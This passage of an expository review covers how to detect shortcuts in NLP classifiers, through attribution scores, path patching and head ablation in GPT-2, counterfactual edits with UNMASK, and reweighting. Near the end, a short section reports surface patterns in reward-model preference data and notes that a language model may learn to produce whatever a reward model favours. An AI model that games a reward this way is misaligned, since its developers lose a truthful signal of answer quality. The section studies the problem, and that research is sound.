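| Gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

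All four methods found the single token in the LSTM, but none did nearly as well on the token in context. The gradient norm was the best method for BERT and one of the worst for the LSTM on two-token shortcuts, where it typically found only one of the two tokens. Success with one model or one simple shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

Small changes within a method also affected the scores. Averaging the derivatives instead of taking their length lowered BERT's score on the single token from 0.99 to about 0.40, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. The integrated gradients in the table use mask tokens as BERT's baseline, and using padding tokens instead lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.28. All these results come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

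Of the methods used on the "eastwood" review, the gradient norm gave the name the highest score. Its record with BERT is a reason to take seriously the suspicion that the classifier relies on the name, but a norm is never negative, so it can't show which label the name favours.

### A good actor and a bad actor

The special tokens used by Bastings and colleagues don't occur in normal writing, and they determine the label completely. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more realistic shortcut, the names of actors in film reviews. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify 24,862 reviews as positive or negative. About 0.3% of the reviews contained the name of an actor they had tied to one label, either a "good" actor tied to positive reviews or a "bad" actor tied to negative ones. (The paper gives this share as 0.03% in one place,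 but its count of 72 reviews is 0.29% of the total.)

They then tested the classifier on reviews in which only the name differed. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Actor named in the review | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" actor | 96.78 | 33.43 |
| Original actor | 84.09 | 69.91 |
| "Bad" actor | 54.30 | 87.41 |

With the "bad" actor, accuracy on positive reviews fell by 29.8 points. With the "good" actor, accuracy on negative reviews fell by 36.5 points, and the classifier labeled two thirds of them positive. The average drop was 33 points. The rest of each review stayed the same, so these drops measure how much the predictions depend on the name.

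The name also raised accuracy when its usual label matched the review's, by 12.7 points for positive reviews and 17.5 for negative ones. Relying on the names would therefore raise accuracy on an ordinary test set where they kept those labels. The effect would be hard to notice, because if the names were as rare there as in training, reviews containing them could change overall accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

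Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the frequency of the names and their purity, which is the share of a name's occurrences that have the expected label. In the earlier invented counts, the politician's name had a purity of 75%. The shortcut was stronger when the name was more frequent and when it was purer. Both properties can be counted in the training data, but nobody could have predicted from the counts alone that 72 reviews would outweigh the text of so many others.

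### Path patching

Eshuijs and colleagues knew that the predictions depended on the name, so they could study how it influenced the output. GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the model makes its prediction at the last position, which alone has access to the whole text. A head there can read information directly from the name or use information that other heads have already moved.

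To separate these routes, they used path patching, a method that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had introduced to study how GPT-2 completes sentences with names. It takes three passes through the model:

1. The model processes a review with one name, and the researchers store the output of every head.
2. The model processes the same review with a different name, and they store the outputs again.
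3. The model processes the first review once more. The researchers replace one head's output with its value from the second pass and hold the other heads at their values from the first.

The change in the prediction is then the head's direct effect. Suppose head A copies the actor's name to a later position and head B uses the copy to produce a label. If the researchers replaced A's output and let everything else respond, the prediction would change because B received different information. If they hold B fixed, the change through B disappears, so A has little direct effect. They can find A by repeating the procedure with B's input as the target instead of the model's output, working backwards from the prediction to the name.

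Eshuijs and colleagues found that the model processes the name in two stages. In the early layers, the vector at the name's position gains information about what the name implies. In the late layers, a few heads attend from the last position to the name and write label information into the vector that determines the prediction. The most important is head 2 of layer 11, the last layer if numbering starts at zero, as it usually does for GPT-2.

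They then patched the whole circuit at once, which reproduced 57% of the shortcut's effect in one case and 69% in the other. These figures support the two-stage account, but the remaining 43% and 31% must have come through routes outside the circuit or interactions it leaves out.

The paper describes the heads as making premature decisions that bypass the context. GPT-2's design partly supports this description. The vector at the name's position can't contain information about later words, so if the name comes early in a review, whatever a late head retrieves from that position is independent of nearly all of the reviewer's opinion. But "premature evidence" might be a better description than "premature decision", because the label information is only one contribution to the final prediction. The classifier still labelled 54% of positive reviews correctly despite the "bad" actor, so in many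 cases the rest of the review outweighed the name.

### Attention multiplied by what it carries

The late heads attend to the name, but their attention weights alone would not have shown that they affect the label, since a heavily attended vector may contribute nothing. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore combine the weight with the information that it brings in. Their method, head-based token attribution (HTA), can be written for one head as

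HTAᵢ = αₙᵢ (oᵢ · d)

Here αₙᵢ is the attention weight that the last position *n* gives to token *i*. The vector oᵢ is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, which is what the head would add to the last position if it attended only to token *i*. The direction *d* is the output vector for "positive" minus the output vector for "negative", so oᵢ · d is positive when oᵢ favours a positive label.

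This is the transformer's counterpart of αᵢ(w·hᵢ), the contribution of a word in attention pooling.

Eshuijs and colleagues compare HTA with LIME and integrated gradients and conclude that it is effective at detecting shortcuts. LIME and integrated gradients change the input and record what happens to the output, so they include every route from a word to the prediction, whereas HTA includes only the direct contribution of the heads that the researcher selects. HTA can therefore separate the name's contribution through the shortcut heads from that of sentiment words elsewhere, which a single LIME score can't do. But a word that scores close to zero in HTA can still affect the prediction through another head.

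Once the heads are known, HTA also takes less computation, because one pass through the model supplies all the weights and vectors. LIME has to run the model on many masked copies of each text, and in tests by Bastings and colleagues it worked better with 1,000 copies than with 100. Integrated gradients needs a separate derivative at every step. Finding the heads for HTA is harder, because path patching requires pairs of reviews that differ in the shortcut, so the researcher has to know at least one example of it beforehand.

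The reliance on the last position is another weakness. In "Eastwood's performance is", the vector at "performance" can already contain information about Eastwood. If a late head picks up that information from "performance", HTA credits "performance". The score then correctly identifies the position the head used, but it is misleading about which word made the difference. Rerunning the classifier with another name in the review would reveal the mistake.

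### Switching off the heads

Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the heads to test whether the shortcut depends on them. In this experiment, the misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points with the heads on and 6 points with them off. This is stronger evidence than any heatmap because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and most of the effect disappeared.

A smaller drop is an improvement only if the classifier's accuracy on reviews with their original names stays high. A classifier that called every review positive would have no drop, because changing the name could never change its answer.

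Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, gives an example of how ablation (switching off parts of a model) can mislead. He tested a method that is supposed to find the attention heads responsible for social bias in two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Switching off one set of heads seemed to reduce the rate of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the model's answers had become impossible to classify. None of the sets he tested actually reduced the rate. Alam recommends comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layers. He drew ten random sets for each model because a single random set could give almost any result.

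His criticism applies less strongly to the actor names. The method he tested selects attention heads by a score, and he could not separate that score from other properties of the answers, such as whether they name a social group. Eshuijs and colleagues selected heads by intervening on the model, using reviews that differed only in the actor's name.

### When other heads take over

A transformer can also compensate for missing heads. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences about two people. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John hands someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. The researchers found three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they switched off all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads with different roles took over the copying. They suspect dropout is the cause, since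 this training technique randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks that have substitutes.

A small effect from switching off a head therefore doesn't prove that the model was not using it. The fall from 30 to 6 points suggests that other heads did not fully replace the ones for actor names, although the remaining 6 points could come from heads that partly replaced them, from parts of the model that were already contributing, or from both. In further training runs, reported in the appendix of *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, other heads mattered most. The finding about head 2 of layer 11 thus applies to one trained model, and anyone who wants to remove a shortcut from a newly trained classifier has to search for the heads again.

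### A name shortcut spread over many heads

Some models may have no small group of heads to switch off. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers questions about a text by choosing among several options. Each option has a short name and a description of when it applies. To test whether the model relies on the name or the description, they moved each name to another option's description. A version they had trained further on their own data chose the option with the right name but the wrong description in 59% of 951 questions.

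On a sample of 320 questions, the rate was 67%. Laya computes each option's score at a special marker token. When the researchers blocked attention from these markers to the option names in four of the 28 layers, the rate fell to 16%. Accuracy with the names in their proper places stayed at 90%, so general damage to the model does not explain the drop. Switching off any single attention head changed the rate by at most 9 percentage points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the total effect of all heads.

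Khan and colleagues also compared attention weights with these causal effects. Blocking attention to the names tended to matter more in layers whose markers attended more to them, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Across individual heads the correlation was 0.01. Attention weights therefore indicated fairly well which layers used the names, but not which heads. The questions were synthetic and all the versions of Laya share one architecture, so the result doesn't show which pattern is more common.

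They also trained a version on examples with shuffled names, which reduced its use of the shortcut to 11% across all 951 questions. When they blocked this version's attention to the descriptions, it followed the names again in 56% to 58% of cases. The training had apparently left the old route in place and strengthened a competing one. A classifier that no longer reacts to an actor's name in ordinary reviews might still contain the shortcut and rely on it again when a review contains little other evidence.

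### What actor names leave out

GPT-2 has far fewer parameters than current language models. An actor's name is also an unusually simple shortcut, because it occupies a few adjacent tokens and indicates the same label regardless of the rest of the review. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts based on the occurrence of particular words, such as actor names, from those based on a text's style or the concepts it mentions. If a classifier relies on the style of a whole review, a head may have no single position to attend to, and the token scores may show nothing conspicuous.

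Like any other score for single tokens, HTA can't show how words interact to create context incongruity. The closest test to this used an ordered pair, where the label depended on the order of two tokens. Even when a method ranked both tokens at the top, its scores could not show that their order mattered.

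## Editing the suspect word out of the text

When researchers plant actor names in film reviews, they know in advance which words to test. In an ordinary collection, they first have to find suspicious words and then determine which of them the classifier uses. Word counts are a starting point, but as *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) explains, they don't even show whether the correct label depends on a word. A word can be more common under one label even though changing it would never change the correct label. Conversely, in the balanced table of "love", "hate", "praised" and "ignored", no word is informative by itself, but changing any one of them switches the text between sarcastic and sincere.

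Much of the work on this problem uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for inference. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, and an easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) identified "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as strong indicators of contradiction, and found that cues left by the writers are enough to classify more than half of MNLI correctly. Exceptions are rare, with only 1,521 entailments containing one of these four words among the 206,175 pairs in the training set that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes.

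### Attention weights and a second collection

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces an automatic search for such words. In one example, a film review calls Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" but says he failed this time. A classifier that has learned to associate "Spielberg" with praise labels the review positive.

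Their search starts with attention weights. BERT's output layer takes its input from a special token at the start of the text. Wang and colleagues take the weights that this token gives to each word in the last layer, average them over the heads, and multiply them by the probability of the predicted label, with a minus sign if that label is negative. They average each word's scores over the collection and divide by the total for the whole vocabulary. The result, I, then goes into a formula that penalises rare words:

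Î = log I − λ / log(1 + c)

Here c is the number of times the word occurs. When λ is 4, a word that occurs once loses 5.8 points and a word that occurs 1,000 times loses 0.6.

Ravuru and Srivastava cite integrated gradients when they describe this method, but Wang and colleagues used integrated gradients only in an extra comparison, where they worked about as well as attention. The formula can also fail when a word occurs mainly in texts that the classifier labels negative, because the value of I can then be negative and have no logarithm. The most important words they list for film reviews, such as "terrific" and "exhilarating", are all favourable.

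Both shortcuts and good evidence can receive high attention, so the search has two further steps. Wang and colleagues first run the same classifier on a second collection and look for words that rank much lower there. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. But this comparison would also flag "delicious", which is fair evidence about a restaurant. They then replace each remaining word with near-synonyms and drop the original word from the list if the classifier's accuracy hardly changes.

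Three crowd workers evaluated the lists by judging whether each word determines the sentiment of the sentences it appears in. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 words that they judged irrelevant to sentiment.

| Collection | Attention only | With second collection | With synonyms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Yelp reviews | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78 | 100 | 100 |

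The search finds words that should not matter, such as the brand name "Cuisinart" in kitchen reviews. But the workers judged the words without testing the classifier, so their answers don't show whether it uses them.

Replacing a word with a synonym can test whether the classifier relies on it, but the replacement may also make the sentence ungrammatical. One review hoped that a product "would keep bread I made fresh". When Wang and colleagues replaced "bread" with "loaf", the prediction changed from negative to positive. The classifier may have relied on "bread", or it may have reacted to the broken grammar. In sarcasm detection, a suspect word may be a politician's name, which has no synonym. If both collections contain tweets from the same months, the name may also appear with sarcasm in both and never be identified as suspect.

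### From a pattern to a tested shortcut

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK method doesn't require a second collection of texts. To see how it would work for sarcasm, suppose a collection has 5,000 texts, half of them sarcastic, and a politician called Hargrove appears in 150 sarcastic texts and 50 others. The odds ratio is about 3.1, as in the earlier invented counts.

First, the language model GPT-4o reads small batches of texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the word "Hargrove" occurs. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and the program removes duplicates. On MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to 172.

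UNMASK then applies the significance test and the replication described earlier, setting aside 30% of the texts for the replication. A pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both the test and the replication. Among the texts set aside, about 45 sarcastic texts and 15 others would name Hargrove, a difference that chance would produce in only about one in 10,000 collections. UNMASK ranks the patterns that pass by odds ratio, by how many texts with the associated label they cover, and by how often that label is correct when they occur, then keeps the top ten.

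The program now uses the classifier for the first time. It runs it on texts that contain the cue but don't have the label the cue usually goes with, here the 50 sincere texts that name Hargrove. Suppose the classifier labels 20 of them (40%) sarcastic, compared with 12% of the sincere texts without the name. This suggests that it relies on the name, but people may also write about Hargrove more mockingly, even when they are sincere, and the classifier may be responding to the mocking style.

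To separate the name from its context, GPT-4o makes a counterfactual edit, a minimal change that removes the name but keeps the correct label. For example, it might replace "Hargrove" with "The minister" in the sarcastic text "Hargrove has really fixed the trains. I only waited two hours today." The program checks that the name is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the correct label. If the name remains or the labels don't match, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

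The classifier then processes both versions, and the program calculates

Δp = p(sarcastic | edited text) − p(sarcastic | original text)

If the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.71, the change, Δp, is −0.21. A single text is weak evidence, so the program averages Δp over many pairs of original and edited texts. If the average over 100 pairs is −0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.30, the standard error is 0.03 and the average is four standard errors below zero. UNMASK counts a pattern as used by the classifier if the average fall exceeds 0.03 and the paired test gives a p-value below 0.01. The name would meet both criteria.

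### Negation and word overlap

Ravuru and Srivastava applied these steps to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI, with three training runs each. They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten patterns, with changes in percentage points that appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
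| More than two words shared by both sentences | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
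| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The introduction to UNMASK attributes the odds ratio of 2.86 to "never" alone, but the detailed results show that it comes from a test for any of 21 negation words.

The pattern with the largest effect, word overlap, has a modest odds ratio but occurs in 88.5% of the entailments. The pattern with the highest odds ratio occurs in only 1% of the contradictions. BERT's negative result on this pattern is inconclusive. The average fall of 7.4 points is similar to the fall for negation words, but it comes from only 27 different sentence pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a sample this small had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, though they still think BERT doesn't use the pattern.

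All ten patterns had passed the check on texts with a disagreeing label, for both models. Without the edits, RoBERTa would have seemed to rely on all ten.

They then tried to reduce the models' reliance on the patterns and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers", but a classifier that relies on overlap predicts that it does. BERT's accuracy on HANS was 52.4%, about the same as guessing. The most successful method trained BERT together with a small model that received only the patterns, so BERT gained little from learning what the patterns already predicted. This raised BERT's accuracy to 65.0%. RoBERTa improved from 74.5% to 78.6%.

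Much of BERT's improvement may not require such elaborate patterns. A simpler version of the same remedy reached 63.8% with UNMASK's patterns and 60.5% with single words chosen for their correlation with a label, though the single-word result comes from one training run.

HANS is also an imperfect measure of reliance on overlap. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested a larger RoBERTa on pairs with high overlap that are not entailments. The model classified 56.2% of these pairs correctly in HANS but 93.6% in MNLI. Many of the HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive, so the model may get them wrong because the grammar is unfamiliar rather than because it relies on overlap.

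### Reweighting by discovered groups

Because each pattern is a line of code, it can also sort the training texts into groups without human annotation. In the first invented collection, the politician's name and the label would split the texts into four groups, the smallest with 20 texts. Taking 20 texts from each group gives a balanced set in which the odds ratio is 1. The Deep Feature Reweighting method retrains only the classifier's output layer on such a set.

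Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, each defined by a label and one of eight identities mentioned in the comment. It rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier work had reached 70.1% for BERT with groups labelled by hand. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

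Six of the ten patterns found in CivilComments contain identity terms, which also caused errors in the hate speech classifiers described earlier. The patterns do not include "male" or "female", but the balanced groups evidently didn't need to match the hand-labelled ones exactly.

The same method failed on MNLI, where BERT's accuracy on its worst group fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Retraining the output layer can only change how much weight the classifier gives to information already in its vectors. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that this isn't enough for inference because its cues are spread over three labels and many kinds of sentence structure.

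### The null result on sentiment

To check that UNMASK doesn't simply confirm every strong correlation, Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on two collections of film reviews, where most of the selected patterns were lists of sentiment words such as "terrible" or "superb". The average odds ratios were about 5, well above that for negation words in MNLI. Thirteen patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT met the criteria for none of them. Removing a pattern changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.3 points in one collection and 0.7 in the other.

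This shows that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee a positive result. It doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment words, as the paper's appendix suggests. GPT-4o had to keep each review's sentiment, so an edited negative review still had to contain evidence that it was negative. The result shows that BERT could use this evidence when "terrible" was gone. In a further experiment, erasing the directions in BERT's vectors that corresponded to the patterns lowered accuracy on the longer reviews from 92.1% to 72.2%, so BERT needs this kind of information.

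In CivilComments, by contrast, the largest effect came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which lowered the probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are good evidence of toxicity, so relying on them is not a shortcut.

A change in probability can understate an effect when the classifier is very confident, as with the shuffled attention weights. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use log-odds instead in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They assume that the cue and the relevant content are independent within each label, and that the classifier has learned the training distribution exactly. Under these assumptions, changing the cue shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every text. For a cue that is present or absent, this amount is the logarithm of the odds ratio.

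For Hargrove's name, the shift is log 3.13, or 1.14. Removing the name would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.24, and 0.90 to 0.74, but 0.99 only to 0.97. The last change falls below UNMASK's limit of 0.03, although the classifier relies on the name equally in all three cases. If BERT was very confident about most film reviews, that may also explain some of the small changes. But none of the thirteen was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign of a small but consistent effect.

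### Patterns in reward-model data

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores the language model's answers. If a reward model favours a surface pattern, the language model may learn to produce it. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for such patterns in RewardBench2, a six-part benchmark of prompts with preferred and rejected answers.

In the safety part, preferred answers were far more likely to refuse a prompt about personal information (odds ratio 161) or contain an apology (25.5). In the Focus part, rejected answers were more likely to exceed 300 words (6.4) or contain more than three bullet points (6.1). In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was more common in preferred answers (22.7). In another part, so were the names of the Hogwarts houses (3.6), which the researchers attribute to the topics of a few questions. In the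 part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 patterns passed.

These patterns are correlations in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava had no reward model to test, so they did not make any edits or check whether a model uses the patterns. Some of the patterns may be legitimate, since refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer. *RATE* (2024) describes a causal test that could be run next. A language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, such as its length, and then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, should cancel side effects of rewriting, such as smoother wording.

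### What else an edit changes

UNMASK compares edited texts with originals, so its results include any side effects of the editing. One remedy would be to make edits of similar size that leave the cue in place. If these also lowered the predicted probability, removing the cue could not fully explain the drop.

An edit may also change the correct label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The other five MNLI edits were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". But if 10% of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the classifier correctly lowered its probability of "contradiction" by 80 points for each, the average would fall by 8 points, which is as large as the whole effect for negation words.

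Comparing the two models answers part of this objection. BERT and RoBERTa processed the same edited texts, and for three patterns, only BERT's predictions changed by more than 3 points on average. If the edits had often changed the correct label, RoBERTa's predictions should have changed too, because it is the more accurate model. This argument doesn't apply to the six patterns that affected both models.

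The automatic judge is also a language model. Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority on 80.3% of 1,350 sentence pairs chosen because people disagreed about them. The edits should be easier to judge than these pairs, and using models from two different companies reduces the risk that the judge shares the editor's tendencies. But both may still misread the same sentence, which is probably more likely with sarcasm than with inference.

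An edit can also remove too little. In one published example, about a style of temple building, the editor replaced "no one knows" with "unknown" and "neither" with "cannot". The program accepts "cannot" because the word is not on its list of 21 negation words, although the instructions forbid replacing a cue with a synonym. If BERT relies on negation in general, such an edit leaves the cue in place and makes the effect look smaller than it is.

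### When the name is part of the sarcasm

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature that a model should not rely on alone. Some are irrelevant, such as the name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", since replacing it with another director's name wouldn't change the sentiment. Others are necessary, such as "not" in a sentence that contradicts another only because of the negation. Joshi and colleagues define a word's probability of necessity as the probability that the correct label would change if another suitable word replaced it. A good classifier's prediction should stay the same after the replacement if this probability is low, but should change if it is high, in which case the change is no sign of a shortcut.

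A politician's name may or may not contribute to the sarcasm. In the text about the trains, the two-hour wait makes the praise sarcastic whoever is responsible. But in the earlier example, "another triumph for open government", naming a minister known for secrecy would help make the praise sarcastic. Replacing the name with "the minister" may leave a sincere compliment. The probability of "sarcastic" should then fall, and UNMASK would wrongly count the drop as reliance on a shortcut unless the judge rejected the edit. A judge who doesn't know the minister's reputation might misread both versions.

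Work on tweets with images includes both rewrites that replace names and rewrites that keep them. Guo and colleagues replaced entities in their training data to create additional texts with the opposite label. *Debiasing Multimodal Sarcasm Detection with Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes rewrites that make a sincere text sarcastic while keeping the entity and similar wording. The writer may also be ridiculing the person or thing named. According to *Automatic Identification of Sarcasm Target* (2016), the target of ridicule may be a word in the text or something the text doesn't mention, so deleting the name can leave the ridicule intact but make its target harder to identify.

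A sound edit for sarcasm would therefore replace the name instead of deleting it, and keep several things fixed:

- the literal sentiment and the situation it refers to
- the message that the text answers, if there is one
- the target's role, and what readers know about the target that bears on the remark
- length, hashtags, punctuation and tone

People who know the context should then judge whether both versions are equally sarcastic, without knowing which is the original.

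Replacing the name shows only whether the prediction depends on it. To find out whether the classifier uses the clash between the thanks and the delay, a researcher also needs a test that keeps the name but removes the clash. In the invented example below, Lindqvist is another transport minister with a similar reputation. The last three columns give the probability of "sarcastic" from three classifiers: one that relies on Hargrove's name, one that relies on the word "late", and one that compares the thanks with the delay.

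| Text | Correct label | Name | "Late" | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you, Hargrove, my train was two hours late. | Sarcastic | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Thank you, Lindqvist, my train was two hours late. | Sarcastic | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Thank you, Hargrove, my train was on time. | Sincere | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Shame on you, Hargrove, my train was two hours late. | Sincere | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

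Swapping the names shows the first classifier's reliance on them. The other two classifiers look equally good until "thank you" is changed to "shame on you", which removes the clash between the thanks and the delay but keeps the delay in the text. Testing only one side of the clash would miss this difference.

Maladry, Lefever and colleagues took a similar approach to irony in *A Fine Line Between Irony and Sincerity*. They looked for correlations between labels and likely trigger words, including positive adjectives, intensifiers and topical nouns, then compared a model's predictions before and after replacing such triggers.

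People can also write the edits. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), crowd workers revised film reviews so that the opposite label applied, with instructions to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) describes the iSarcasm collection, which contains sarcastic tweets paired with sincere versions by the same writers. Because the writers know what they meant, these pairs are less likely to include an edit by someone who misunderstood the tweet. But the writers were free to change the wording, so a difference in the predictions may come from other words as well as from the missing sarcasm.

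Small edits do not work on some texts. *Reverse-Engineering Satire* (2019) analyses a game in which players make satirical headlines serious with as few changes as possible. Changing two words worked better than changing one, but larger edits helped almost no further because some headlines were so absurd that they stayed funny even after extensive changes.
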